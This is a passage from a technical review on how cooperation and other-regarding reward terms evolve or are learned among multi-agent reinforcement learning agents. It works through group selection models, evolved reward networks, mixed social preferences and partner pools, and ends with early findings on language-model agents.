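If the system copies agents by material payoff alone, an other-regarding term becomes less common, as it does under random matching. Suppose ten agents all play the donation game with one another, five with w = 0.5 and five selfish. Each cooperator has four cooperators among its nine partners and earns 0.33 per game on average. Each selfish agent has five cooperators among its partners and earns 1.67. If two of the lowest scorers copy a selfish agent, three cooperators remain, and the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.6.

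Random changes to the weights do not reverse this. A selfish agent whose weight rises to 0.1 still defects, while a cooperator whose weight falls from 0.4 to 0.3 starts defecting and scores higher. Measuring fitness over more games hurts cooperators further, because they can get ahead only by being lucky in their partners, and luck matters less over more games.

The method also favours whatever scores best at the moment. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that this can lower performance later in training. The risk is especially high for agents whose partners take time to respond, such as McAvoy and colleagues' fairness-mediated learners.

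### Gains between groups and losses within them

Selection can act on groups as well as on their members. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that altruism can spread because altruistic groups do better than selfish ones, even though selfish members do better within every group.

Suppose two groups of ten agents play the donation game only within their own group. Nine agents cooperate in the first group and one in the second. Each agent leaves a number of offspring equal to 2 plus its average payoff, and the offspring stay in its group.

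| | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 9 of 10 (90%) | 33 of 38 (87%) |
| Second group | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 22 (5%) |
| Both together | 10 of 20 (50%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises in the population, because the group with more cooperators grows faster. Hamilton's rule also predicts this rise. Cooperators meet another cooperator 80 per cent of the time, while selfish agents meet one 20 per cent of the time, so r is 0.6, well above the threshold of 1/3. Had the groups started with eight and two cooperators, r would have been 0.29, and the overall share would have fallen to 49 per cent.

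The gain does not last if the groups stay as they are. Selfish agents keep increasing inside the larger group and eventually take it over. For cooperation to persist, groups of mostly cooperators must keep forming.

*Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models selection between groups that can split. The population consists of m groups with at most n members each. Agents reproduce one at a time, those with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and offspring join their parent's group. When a group exceeds its limit, it occasionally splits in two and a random group disappears. Otherwise, a random member of the full group dies. Cooperative groups grow faster, so they split more often.

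If splits are rare, one type has always taken over a group before it splits. A new cooperator must then succeed twice, first within its group and then, through the group's descendants, across the population. Let s be a small number for the strength of selection. The chance of each success is

- within the group: (1/n) × (1 − s(c(n − 1) + b)/2);
- across the groups: (1/m) × (1 + s(b − c)(m − 1)/2).

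By luck alone the chances would be 1/n and 1/m. Selection therefore favours cooperation if the increase in the second line outweighs the reduction in the first, which requires (b − c)(m − 1) > c(n − 1) + b. Rearranging gives b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). When there are many groups, this is close to Traulsen and Nowak's simple rule:

b/c > 1 + n/m.

Many small groups thus favour cooperation more than a few large ones. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation in groups of ten requires more than five groups under the simple rule and more than seven under the exact one. In groups of a hundred, it requires more than fifty groups.

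The rule assumes weak selection, rare splits, many large groups and no movement between them. Migration raises the threshold. *Group selection and kin selection* (Lehmann, Keller and colleagues, 2007) gives the increase as the probability that an offspring migrates divided by the probability that a full group splits. If the two probabilities are equal, b/c must exceed 2 + n/m, and the running example, with groups of ten, needs more than ten groups.

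Lehmann and colleagues also derive the rule without treating groups as a separate level of selection. Between splits, all members of a group descend from one ancestor, so relatedness within groups is 1 by the time the groups compete. Group-level selection in this model therefore works through full assortment. Traulsen and Nowak had presented it as a distinct process. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) continues the argument over how to describe it.

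A further assumption is that every group competes equally with every other. *The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) shows that cooperation can do much worse when groups compete mainly with their neighbours, because a cooperative group's neighbours tend to be cooperative too and are therefore harder to beat. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* studies groups that compete in pairs and conjectures that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does not persist when competition between groups is below a minimum strength.

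### Evolving a reward network

A 2019 experiment by Wang, Hughes and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing individual selection, assortment and group-level selection among trained agents. It used 50 agents and ran 500 episodes of Cleanup or Harvest in parallel, with five of the agents in each.

The small neural network that computed each agent's added reward received one number for each of the five players, with the agent's own always first. Each of its two hidden units formed a weighted sum of these numbers, added a constant, and passed on the result if it was positive and zero otherwise. The added reward was a weighted sum of the two outputs. Evolution set all 14 of the network's parameters, which were 12 weights and two constants.

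Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of input. The backward-looking version used a running total of each player's recent payoffs, which faded by 2.5 per cent per step, so an apple counted half as much after about 27 steps. The forward-looking version used each player's estimate of its future payoff.

One apple adds 40 to these running totals over time, so a coefficient of 0.025 on another player's total has roughly the same effect as w = 1 if we ignore the discount on later rewards.

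An agent's fitness was a moving average in which each new episode had a weight of 0.001. The system waited four million steps, or 4,000 full episodes, before it could replace an agent, which gave the agent time to learn from its reward term. Mutations moved the numbers in a reward network up or down by 0.1.

In one set-up, each agent had its own reward network, and the system copied whole agents, including their reward networks, according to their individual payoffs. In another, the reward networks formed a separate population. The system drew one network per episode, gave it to all five players, and scored it on their total payoff. It still copied the players' policies according to their individual payoffs.

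The system matched agents either at random or assortatively, by ranking them on how cooperative they had recently been and grouping those of similar rank. In Cleanup, it measured cooperation by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it treated agents that had earned less than the group's average as cooperative.

The table gives the total payoff of the five players in each version with backward-looking inputs.

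| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | random | about 0 | about 400 |
| None | assortative | no better | no better |
| One per agent | random | no better | moderately better |
| One per agent | assortative | very high | very high |
| Shared, scored on the group's total | random | very high | very high |

The 400 in Harvest is what the group collects if everyone gathers apples as fast as possible. The versions in the last two rows did about as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand, with coefficients found by a search over possible values.

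With random matching and a separate network for each agent, the networks tended to become selfish as they evolved, as theory predicts. The moderate improvement in Harvest may have come from punishment. In that game, agents with their own networks fired at one another more often than agents that shared a backward-looking network did, and an agent that deters others from overharvesting can gain from the apples that survive. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

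Assortative matching without a reward network made no difference. Selection could in principle have spread cleaning policies, since cleaners met other cleaners. But the agents still learned from selfish rewards in every episode, and learning probably removed the habit of cleaning faster than copying could spread it. With a reward network, selection could act on the reward itself, and learning then reinforced cooperation.

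### Looking back or looking ahead

The forward-looking version did better than training without a reward network when all players shared the network, but its results were generally lower and less stable than the backward-looking version's. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents must learn to predict their own payoffs before a forward-looking network receives useful inputs. Past payoffs come straight from the game and are accurate from the start.

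Performance became very high when the researchers let each agent's learning also adjust the other agents' predictions. The researchers did not pursue this because the agents would no longer be learning separately.

In Harvest, the shared backward-looking network also led to very equal payoffs, while forward-looking networks led to less equality and more firing. Each hit lowers the group's total by 51, so firing alone can explain much of the forward-looking networks' lower total. In Cleanup, equality fluctuated during training and was generally lower than in Harvest, even when the group did well. Some agents can do most of the cleaning there without lowering the total.

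### Different terms for different games

After 150 million training steps, the best shared networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, the weight on one hidden unit's output was close to zero, so the added reward came mostly from the other unit. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for an agent to find other agents' payoffs rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs.

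If the two units contribute with opposite signs, the reward can rise with others' payoffs up to a point and then fall. For example, if x is a weighted sum of recent payoffs, one unit could add x and the other could subtract twice the amount by which x exceeds 10. The reward would peak at x = 10 and become negative once x passed 20. This fits the researchers' interpretation that agents in Harvest needed a more complex term to keep others from taking too many apples.

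However, the evolved terms cannot be translated into a single weight w. The weights in the first layer were positive but otherwise arbitrary, so the term counted an agent's own recent payoffs as well as those of others. Wang and colleagues attribute the arbitrary values to random matching, which created little selection pressure to treat one co-player differently from another.

The difference between the games is a reason to evolve reward terms, since a designer may not know in advance which form will work. It also suggests that a term evolved in one game may fail in another, though the researchers did not test this by moving networks between games.

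### Sharing the term and scoring the group

The successful version with random matching differed from the unsuccessful one in two ways. All five players had the same reward network, and the system scored that network on their total payoff. Either change might have been enough by itself.

To see why, suppose that in the donation game half the reward terms have w = 0.5, half are selfish, and matching is random. Each cell below gives the average score of a cooperative term, then that of a selfish one.

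| | Scored on one player's payoff | Scored on the pair's total |
|---|---|---|
| **Each player has its own term** | 0.5 and 1.5 | 3 and 1 |
| **Both players share one term** | 2 and 0 | 4 and 0 |

Selection favors the selfish reward term only when each player has its own term and is scored on its own payoff. If the players share a term, its assortment is 1, because a term that makes one player give also makes the other give back. Scoring the pair's total instead credits a cooperative term with the benefit its owner gives away, even if the partner is selfish.

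Wang and colleagues tested individual scoring with separate networks and group scoring with a shared network, so their results do not separate the effect of group scoring from the effect of sharing a network. With a shared network, the average player's payoff is always one fifth of the group's total, so individual and group scoring would rank networks in the same order. Group scoring may therefore have added little beyond a less noisy measurement. With separate networks, group scoring should also favour cooperation, but each network would influence only one of five players, so it might take many more episodes to distinguish a good network from a bad one.

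Selection on individual payoff still affected the policies in the shared version. An agent that ate apples while others cleaned scored higher, and the system copied its policy. The copy then trained on the same reward as everyone else, and this training was evidently enough to maintain cooperation.

This arrangement also differs from Traulsen and Nowak's model because the groups broke up after every episode and policies constantly switched reward networks, so the rule for b/c does not apply. Wang and colleagues compare a shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that hold it do well, regardless of who belongs to them.

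A norm of this kind needs someone to enforce it. In the experiment, the training system assigned the network to every player, so no agent could keep a selfish reward and exploit the others. The experiment shows that selection on group results can find a useful reward term, but it did not test whether the term would last if the agents' owners could remove it.

The assortative version depended on information that only the training system had. The system measured cleaning directly, and agents could not fake their rank. The measure for Harvest is also imperfect, because an agent may earn less than average through poor skill rather than restraint.

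All versions with a reward network gave agents exact information about one another's payoffs or payoff predictions. Wang and colleagues did this to study evolution separately from the quality of the signals, and they propose adding noise or deception in later experiments. Mohamed and colleagues' method of estimating others' payoffs, described earlier, removes the need for exact information, but they applied it to reward terms they had designed by hand.

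It is also unclear how much the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment. The error bands in the paper reflect differences among agents in a population, but those agents trained together and copied one another, so they are not independent samples. No replication appears to have been published, although later papers treat the result as established. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), for instance, cites it as agreeing with evolutionary theory.

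According to the same paper, Kevin McKee and colleagues found that groups in Cleanup whose members had different social preferences earned more in total than uniform groups. This complicates the case for a shared network, which excludes such mixtures, although the players can still learn different policies from it.

### Later work on learned reward terms

Evolution finds a better reward term by trying random changes, whereas a meta-gradient method calculates which change would help. The method works out how a small change in the reward would alter the agent's next learning step and, in turn, its later performance.

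In the donation game, for example, suppose an agent cooperates with probability p and changes p at each step by 0.1 × (3w − 1), a tenth of the slope of its reward. Raising w by 0.1 raises the next p by 0.03. This increases the pair's total payoff by 0.06 but lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.03, so the method raises w if it is set to maximize the total and lowers w if it is set to maximize the agent's own payoff. If both agents share one weight, each gains 0.06 from the same change, so the method raises w whichever payoff it maximizes. Meta-gradients therefore give the same result as selection in each of the four combinations above.

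*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this method to teams with several objectives. Each agent uses its own set of weights to combine the credit it receives for each objective, and the method adjusts these weights according to their effect on the team's later performance. The method therefore pairs separate reward terms with a group score, as in the top-right cell of the table above. But the weights apply to objectives rather than to other agents' payoffs, and the agents belong to a team from the start, so the paper does not test whether other-regarding terms can evolve in a social dilemma.

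*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) lets a weight on the other player's payoff evolve, with individual material payoff as fitness. The agents play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by their weighted payoffs instead of learning by trial and error, which makes the model similar to the earlier ones with visible preferences.

In small populations with few mutations, one type can take over entirely by chance, and the population may then alternate between periods of high and low altruism. A population of 50 agents could be small enough for this to happen, which is another reason to repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment several times.

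Other recent work also combines sharing with group scoring but evolves something other than a reward. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) searches for written norms that a group of agents shares. In *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026), simulated flocking agents in a group share controller parameters, and selection compares groups by the resources their members gain and by how long they survive. The resource score leaves out exchanges between members, since one member's gain is another's loss. Such transfers don't change a group's total payoff, so selecting on that total puts no direct pressure on a reward term to divide payoffs fairly.

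*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses a language-model coding agent to improve a process that writes programs to play social dilemmas. Copies of one program control all the players. Changing the welfare measure that the coding agent had to maximise led to different kinds of cooperation, including one in which each player had a fixed role.

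## How the choice of training partners changes what is learned

An agent learns a behaviour only if that behaviour brings it a higher reward with its training partners. Two agents with the same reward can therefore learn different strategies if they train with different partners. The table gives the average total payoff of three strategies against four sets of partners in the repeated donation game, with b = 3, c = 1 and an average of ten rounds.

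| Partners | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tit-for-tat | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| All constant defectors | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| Half tit-for-tat, half constant defectors | 5 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Half constant cooperators, half constant defectors | 5 | 15 | 9.5 |

If every partner plays tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns as much as one that retaliates, so it has no reason to learn to retaliate. The two agents behave the same until they meet a constant defector, against which the one that always cooperates loses 10 per game and the one that retaliates loses only 1. A high score with familiar partners is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do with new ones.

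Training with varied partners can teach an agent to cooperate conditionally only if some of those partners' cooperation depends on its own. A mixture of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors rewards an agent for cooperating conditionally. But if half the partners always cooperate and half always defect, an agent earns the highest payoff by defecting on everyone.

A designer can train agents against copies of themselves, which is called self-play, or with separate agents. In self-play, the partner is always equally skilled but also has the same habits, so an agent that never defects never meets a defector. Training with separate agents exposes each one to policies other than its own.

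The designer also decides whether all agents have the same reward function. Agents that learn separately from the same reward function often end up behaving alike, whereas different weights on others' payoffs can produce cooperators and defectors in the same population. Adding past versions of the agents or fixed strategies to the pool preserves behaviour that the current learners have given up. The matching rule determines how often an agent meets each kind of partner. Wang, Hughes and colleagues, for example, used assortative matching.

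### Uniform and mixed preferences

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, compared populations in which all agents had the same social preference with populations in which preferences varied. They expressed each preference as an angle, which psychologists call Social Value Orientation. The angle of an outcome is the arctangent of the others' average payoff divided by the agent's own. It is 45° if the two are equal and 63° if the others average 20 while the agent has 10. Each agent has a target angle, and its training reward is

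own payoff − k × (distance between the actual angle and the target),

where k sets the strength of the penalty. With a target of 0°, the penalty disappears when the others get nothing. With a target of 90°, it disappears when the agent itself gets nothing. Because the penalty depends on a ratio, it doesn't correspond to a fixed weight w.

Each population had 30 agents, and the system drew five at random for every episode. They played Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. For each game, the researchers trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of three angles. They also trained 80 mixed populations, with average targets from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from about 6° to 11°. The table shows the group's total payoff and an equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one earns everything.

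| Targets | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists did well in total but shared the apples very unequally. Most of them learned to give, and a few learned to collect what the others left. Such specialists depend on who else is in the group. For example, if six of the 30 agents were collectors, about 30 per cent of random groups of five would contain no collectors.

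McKee and colleagues also compared median returns, to take account of both the total and its distribution. Mixed populations had higher medians than uniform ones in both HarvestPatch (27.8 versus 15.8) and Cleanup (14.4 versus 4.2). They conclude that mixed populations produce more general policies. By this they mean policies that work across the many groups an agent could join within its own population, since they did not test the agents with outsiders.

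The evidence that variety itself caused the improvement is weaker than it appears from these figures. The researchers did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the high Cleanup total may come from the target angle rather than from variation around it. The only average that both kinds of population share is 45°. At that average, the mixed populations collected somewhat more in HarvestPatch, but the difference was smaller than the typical variation between their runs. Both kinds collected almost nothing in Cleanup. Among mixed populations with a high average, those with a wider spread of targets had a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch. There was no clear effect of this kind in Cleanup.

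McKee and colleagues then examined one successful mixed population in each game. In the river game, agents with higher angles cleaned more and went to clean while they could still see apples to eat. In the patch game, they more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvest over more patches. The agents thus divided the work according to their rewards.

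### Who counts whom

The burden also shifts when agents differ in whose payoffs they count. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) placed agents in a social network and added the payoffs of selected neighbours to each agent's reward, so w is 1 for those neighbours and 0 for everyone else. All agents played Cleanup or Harvest together, so the network affected only their rewards.

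In a star-shaped network of five agents, the central agent's reward is the total payoff of the group, while each other agent's reward counts only its own payoff and the central agent's. In Cleanup, the central agent spent its time cleaning and ate no apples in any of five training runs. In other networks too, at least one of the agents with the most neighbours became the main cleaner and earned the least.

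When agents counted the payoffs of only those neighbours with whom they formed a closed triangle, the cleaners always came from inside the triangles, and agents outside them ate the apples that the cleaning produced. In another version, agents counted the payoffs of the neighbours who linked them to the best-connected agent. That agent then harvested freely and did almost no cleaning.

Agents that counted the payoffs of many others thus did work that earned them no payoff, while agents whose payoffs were counted by others, but who did not count those others in return, could benefit from that work. If a designer chose which agents to copy by individual payoff, the agents that did most of the cleaning would be among the first eliminated. Gao and Ventresca did not select agents, and they set out to study behaviour rather than to find the network with the highest welfare.

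### Tests with unfamiliar partners

To measure how agents cope with newcomers, researchers must test them with partners that took no part in their training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios for this purpose. In the *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) protocol, agents already know the physical environment, so a poor result suggests that they struggled with the social situation rather than the environment.

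Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used this protocol to test whether training with partners of mixed preferences prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners. For the two-player games, they trained four agents with different preferences, equivalent to weights of about −0.27, 0, 1.7 and 3.7 on the partner's payoff. They froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent against them. For comparison, they trained another selfish agent against four frozen agents that had all learned from selfish rewards.

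When trained with the mixed partners, the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors in the stag hunt. In Chicken, where defecting on a cooperator gives the highest payoff and mutual defection the lowest, it learned to defect on cooperators and cooperate with defectors. But in the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to defect on everyone. The four frozen agents had each learned to cooperate or defect regardless of what their partner did, as in the last row of the table at the start of this section.

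The next table shows the new agents' scores with the test partners, which included constant cooperators, constant defectors and several versions of tit-for-tat. Scores are scaled so that, in each scenario, the best of the compared agents gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The mushroom game is a version of Externality Mushrooms, and the researchers trained five partners for it instead of four.

| Trained against | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Mushrooms |
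|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed preferences | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Mixed preferences, with earlier versions | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Selfish agents | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Selfish agents, with earlier versions | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Training with partners of mixed preferences gave the best result only in the stag hunt, and the margin was small given that the experiment had only three training runs. In Chicken, the agent trained against selfish partners scored higher partly because most test partners tended to defect, so the ranking depends on which unfamiliar partners are in the test. Training with earlier, less skilled versions of the partners helped considerably in the mushroom game but not in most other cases.

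These scores count only what the newcomer earns. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can score well by exploiting a constant cooperator, which lowers social welfare. A good score with strangers therefore does not measure how efficiently the agents cooperate.

### Different moral rewards and a choice of partner

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, put agents with very different kinds of reward in the same population. Their prisoner's dilemma is the running example with 1 added to every payoff, so each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In each episode, every agent sees the others' last moves, picks a partner and plays one round. Agents learn both whom to pick and which move to play by Q-learning with a neural network.

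Apart from selfish agents, the researchers used four prosocial types:

| Type | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | sum of both payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting on a partner whose last move was to cooperate, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

Each type has an antisocial opposite. For example, the anti-utilitarian type gets a higher reward when the total payoff is lower, and the aggressive type gets 5 for defecting. The utilitarian reward is an other-regarding term with w = 1. The deontological and kindness rewards include neither the agent's own payoff nor anyone else's.

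Tennant and colleagues trained nine populations of 16 agents for 30,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. In each population, eight agents belonged to one type and the other eight types had one agent each. Cooperation was highest, at about 70 per cent, when utilitarian or kindness agents were in the majority. It settled at about 60 per cent with a deontological majority and was lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority.

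Training with mostly prosocial partners did not turn the selfish agents into cooperators. Where utilitarians were the majority, only about 10 per cent of the selfish agents' moves late in training were cooperative, and some of those were random exploration. Selfish agents cooperated most, close to half the time, when equality agents were the majority. An equality agent gets its full reward whenever both players make the same move, so it may respond to defection by defecting, which a utilitarian has no reason to do. However, much of the equality in that population came from mutual defection.

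Deontological agents earned the lowest material payoffs. They can lose reward only by defecting on a cooperator, which cannot happen if they play with defectors, so they learned to pick anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, who then exploited them. These two antisocial types earned especially high payoffs when deontological agents were in the majority. Selfish agents also often chose deontological and kindness agents, because those agents were easy to exploit.

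Selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more than prosocial ones. This differs from an earlier experiment in which Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi let purely selfish agents choose partners. Those agents all gained from playing with cooperators, so agents known to cooperate got more games. In the mixed populations, some agents' rewards made defectors attractive partners, and selfish agents did not become unpopular despite defecting often. Partner choice protects cooperators only if the agents choosing partners have reason to avoid defectors.

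The agents' types stayed fixed, so the experiment shows which types would have been at a disadvantage under selection, but not how the populations would have evolved. If the system had copied agents according to their material payoff, the deontological agents would have been the most likely to disappear, and the antisocial agents that exploited them would have lost the partners they gained most from.

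### Random weights and uncertain knowledge

In the experiments above, each agent keeps one reward throughout training. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, instead gave agents new weights on one another's payoffs in every episode, and only unreliable information about those weights. Baker used the weights only for training, and in the tests every agent had a purely selfish reward and knew it.

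At the start of each training episode, the system takes these steps:

1. It divides the agents into groups. It first picks at random from all the possible lists of group sizes, including groups of one. Five agents, for example, could form groups of three and two.
2. Within a group, it draws a number between 0 and 1 for each agent's weight on its own payoff and on each other member's. It then scales each agent's weights so that they add up to 1. Agents in different groups put no weight on each other.
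3. For every weight, including those in other agents' rewards, it gives each agent a reading with random noise added. It draws the noise level separately for each agent and each weight, between 0 and a fixed maximum, and tells the agent how noisy its own reading is.

Two agents can be divided in only two ways, so in half of all episodes each is alone and has a selfish reward. In the other half, w is the ratio of two random numbers. Baker's prisoner's dilemma has the incentives of a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2, so a single act of cooperation is worthwhile if w is above 0.5, which is true of the ratio three quarters of the time. An agent's weight is therefore high enough for unconditional cooperation in about 38 per cent of all episodes.

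An agent may thus not know whether its partner has every reason to cooperate or none. Two agents may also have quite different information about their relationship. Baker expected this uncertainty to make agents respond to a partner's behaviour, since it may be a better guide than the noisy reading.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with selfish rewards throughout ended up defecting on each other. Agents trained with random weights cooperated with each other under selfish rewards. They had also learned to reciprocate, defecting more often on a constant defector than on a constant cooperator. Higher maximum noise made cooperation appear sooner. Without noise, reciprocity was less stable, and it never appeared in training when group members also shared rewards almost equally instead of by random amounts.

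Agents learned strong reciprocity only when each had its own readings and its own noise levels. When both agents received the same readings and the same noise levels, they learned to defect. When only the noise levels were the same, they cooperated but were too lenient with partners that always defected.

### Why past versions matter

Baker trained the agents mostly against their own current policy, but each agent had a 10 per cent chance of running an earlier version, drawn at random from all those produced so far. This made reciprocity much more stable, probably because successful training otherwise removes the defectors that make retaliation worthwhile. If all partners play tit-for-tat, always cooperating and tit-for-tat both earn 20 in the running example, so an agent can lose the tendency to retaliate without earning less. If one partner in ten always defects, always cooperating earns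 17 and tit-for-tat earns 17.9, which gives the agent that retaliates a small but consistent advantage.

Training with past versions of the agents mattered even more for reputation. Baker had three agents take turns playing in pairs, while all three watched every round. In one test, an agent sat out until the last round and then played a partner it had only observed. It usually defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained without noise, or with selfish rewards, did not learn this.

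A harder test required a longer memory. An agent first played several rounds with a cooperative partner, then watched that partner play against a constant defector, and finally played both. Ideally, it would cooperate with its earlier partner and defect on the defector. Agents did so only to some extent, and only if they had trained with both noise and a high share of past versions. The test is difficult because the earlier partner may have defected on the defector, and a simple rule such as Image Scoring would give the partner a bad reputation for that.

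The same training also produced teams. In the game Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents names a partner or sits out. Two agents that name each other get 2 each. If the choice isn't mutual, the agent that made it loses 2 and the one it named gains 1. Selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing, while agents trained with random weights formed pairs that usually lasted for most of the episode.

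Oasis is a simulated world where three agents need food and there is enough for two. Agents trained this way died less often there than selfish learners and earned more on average. This was largely because two agents kept the third away from the food. In some versions, one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode.

The method also raised total rewards in Cleanup and Harvest, but random weights worked equally well there with or without uncertainty. These results therefore do not support the explanation that worked for the prisoner's dilemma. Baker also did not test for reciprocity in these two games.

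Baker's agents do not need to keep a reward term for others' payoffs after training, so selection on material payoff has no such term to remove. However, their behaviour still depends on what they are told about their rewards. Baker reports informally that agents generally did better in tests when told that this information was uncertain, even though it was exact. He also found that reputation emerged much more reliably when negative weights were allowed in training. All the experiments used small groups, and the only outsiders in the reciprocity tests were agents that always cooperated or always defected.

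### Cooperation from a mixed pool alone

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) reached cooperation without rewarding learners for each other's payoffs at any stage. They trained two selfish learners in a 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemma with the incentives of a donation game (b = 2, c = 1). Each learner played half its games against the other and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, as in the model of McAvoy and colleagues.

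The learners did not know what kind of partner they had. Each used a neural network with a memory of the whole game so far, so it could adjust to its partner during a game without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Ordinary training changed the parameters only between games.

Weis and colleagues trained some learners with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and others with a method they developed. Their method trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favours moves that lead to higher simulated rewards. Learners trained by either method came to cooperate with each other.

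The learners ended in mutual defection when the researchers left out the fixed strategies. They also did so when the fixed strategies remained but each learner knew from the start whether it faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and which one. Cooperation therefore required both a variety of partners and learners that had to work out during the game whom they were playing.

To explain this result, the researchers reproduced the process in stages, first training a learner against fixed strategies only. It learned to recognise how its partner behaved and to move towards the best response within a single game. This helps because random strategies call for different responses. If the strategies reacted only to the learner's last move, it would earn more by cooperating against about one in eight of them and by defecting against the rest.

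An agent that adapts in this way is vulnerable to extortion, in which its partner makes cooperation worthwhile but keeps most of the gains. In the running example, suppose an extortioner cooperates half the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. If the partner always cooperates, it earns 0.5 per round and the extortioner earns 2.5. If the partner always defects, it soon earns nothing, so an adaptive partner learns to cooperate.

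Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive learner and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When trained with A2C, it earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

In the final experiment, two extortioners trained against each other. In the example above, each act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1 and then raises it by 1.5 on average in the next round, so both gain by cooperating more. As each becomes more likely to answer cooperation with cooperation, the increase in the next round rises towards 3. In the experiment, the two agents moved each other towards cooperation within a game, and training between games reinforced the change.

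Learners in the mixed pool face all these pressures at once. The fixed strategies keep them adaptive, which gives other learners a reason to extort them, and mutual extortion turns into cooperation. Early in training, the learners tried to extort each other at the start of a game, then cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not respond like tit-for-tat. As in the model of McAvoy and colleagues, change happens on two timescales, but here a single agent adapts quickly during a game and slowly between games.

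*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* had found the same path from extortion to cooperation, but its method needed separate groups of fast and slow learners. Weis and colleagues show that ordinary training can be enough if the training pool contains the right partners.

Because the learners' rewards are selfish, they contain no term that lowers material payoff and that selection on payoff would therefore eliminate. Selection could still undermine cooperation by changing the pool of training partners. Random strategies earn less than agents that adapt, so a system that replaced low scorers would tend to discard them. Later learners would then train without the partners that made adaptation useful. Weis and colleagues kept half of all games for these fixed strategies throughout and did not test whether learners that already cooperated would continue to do so if the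 strategies disappeared.

The final stage was also less reliable with A2C. Some pairs of extortioners that had begun to cooperate later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. All the experiments used a single two-player game, so they don't show whether the same pressures would work in larger groups, where reciprocity is harder.

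## Whether the findings hold for language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far started by acting at random and knew only the game they trained on. A language model first learns to predict text and then usually learns to follow instructions. It can play a new game as soon as it has read the rules, but it brings habits from its earlier training. It can also send messages to its partners, and since many people use the same model, it may meet copies of itself.

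These habits depend partly on how people are portrayed in the model's training data. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on invented articles and forum threads about how people use AI. In the prosocial texts, most users wanted to help others, and in the antisocial texts, most wanted to exploit them. They then placed one of the resulting models among four reference agents that shared a resource. All 15 groups with an antisocial model exhausted the resource in under 12 simulated months, while 14 of the 15 groups with a prosocial model sustained it.

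However, the prosocial texts did not produce consistent reciprocity. In a trust game, the model had $10 and chose how much to send to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. When shown a record of three exchanges in which the other player had returned little, both the prosocial and antisocial versions of the model sent nothing. When shown ten such exchanges, the prosocial version sent $4.30 on average, despite the additional evidence of exploitation, and the antisocial version sent almost nothing.

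### Rewards, instructions and rules

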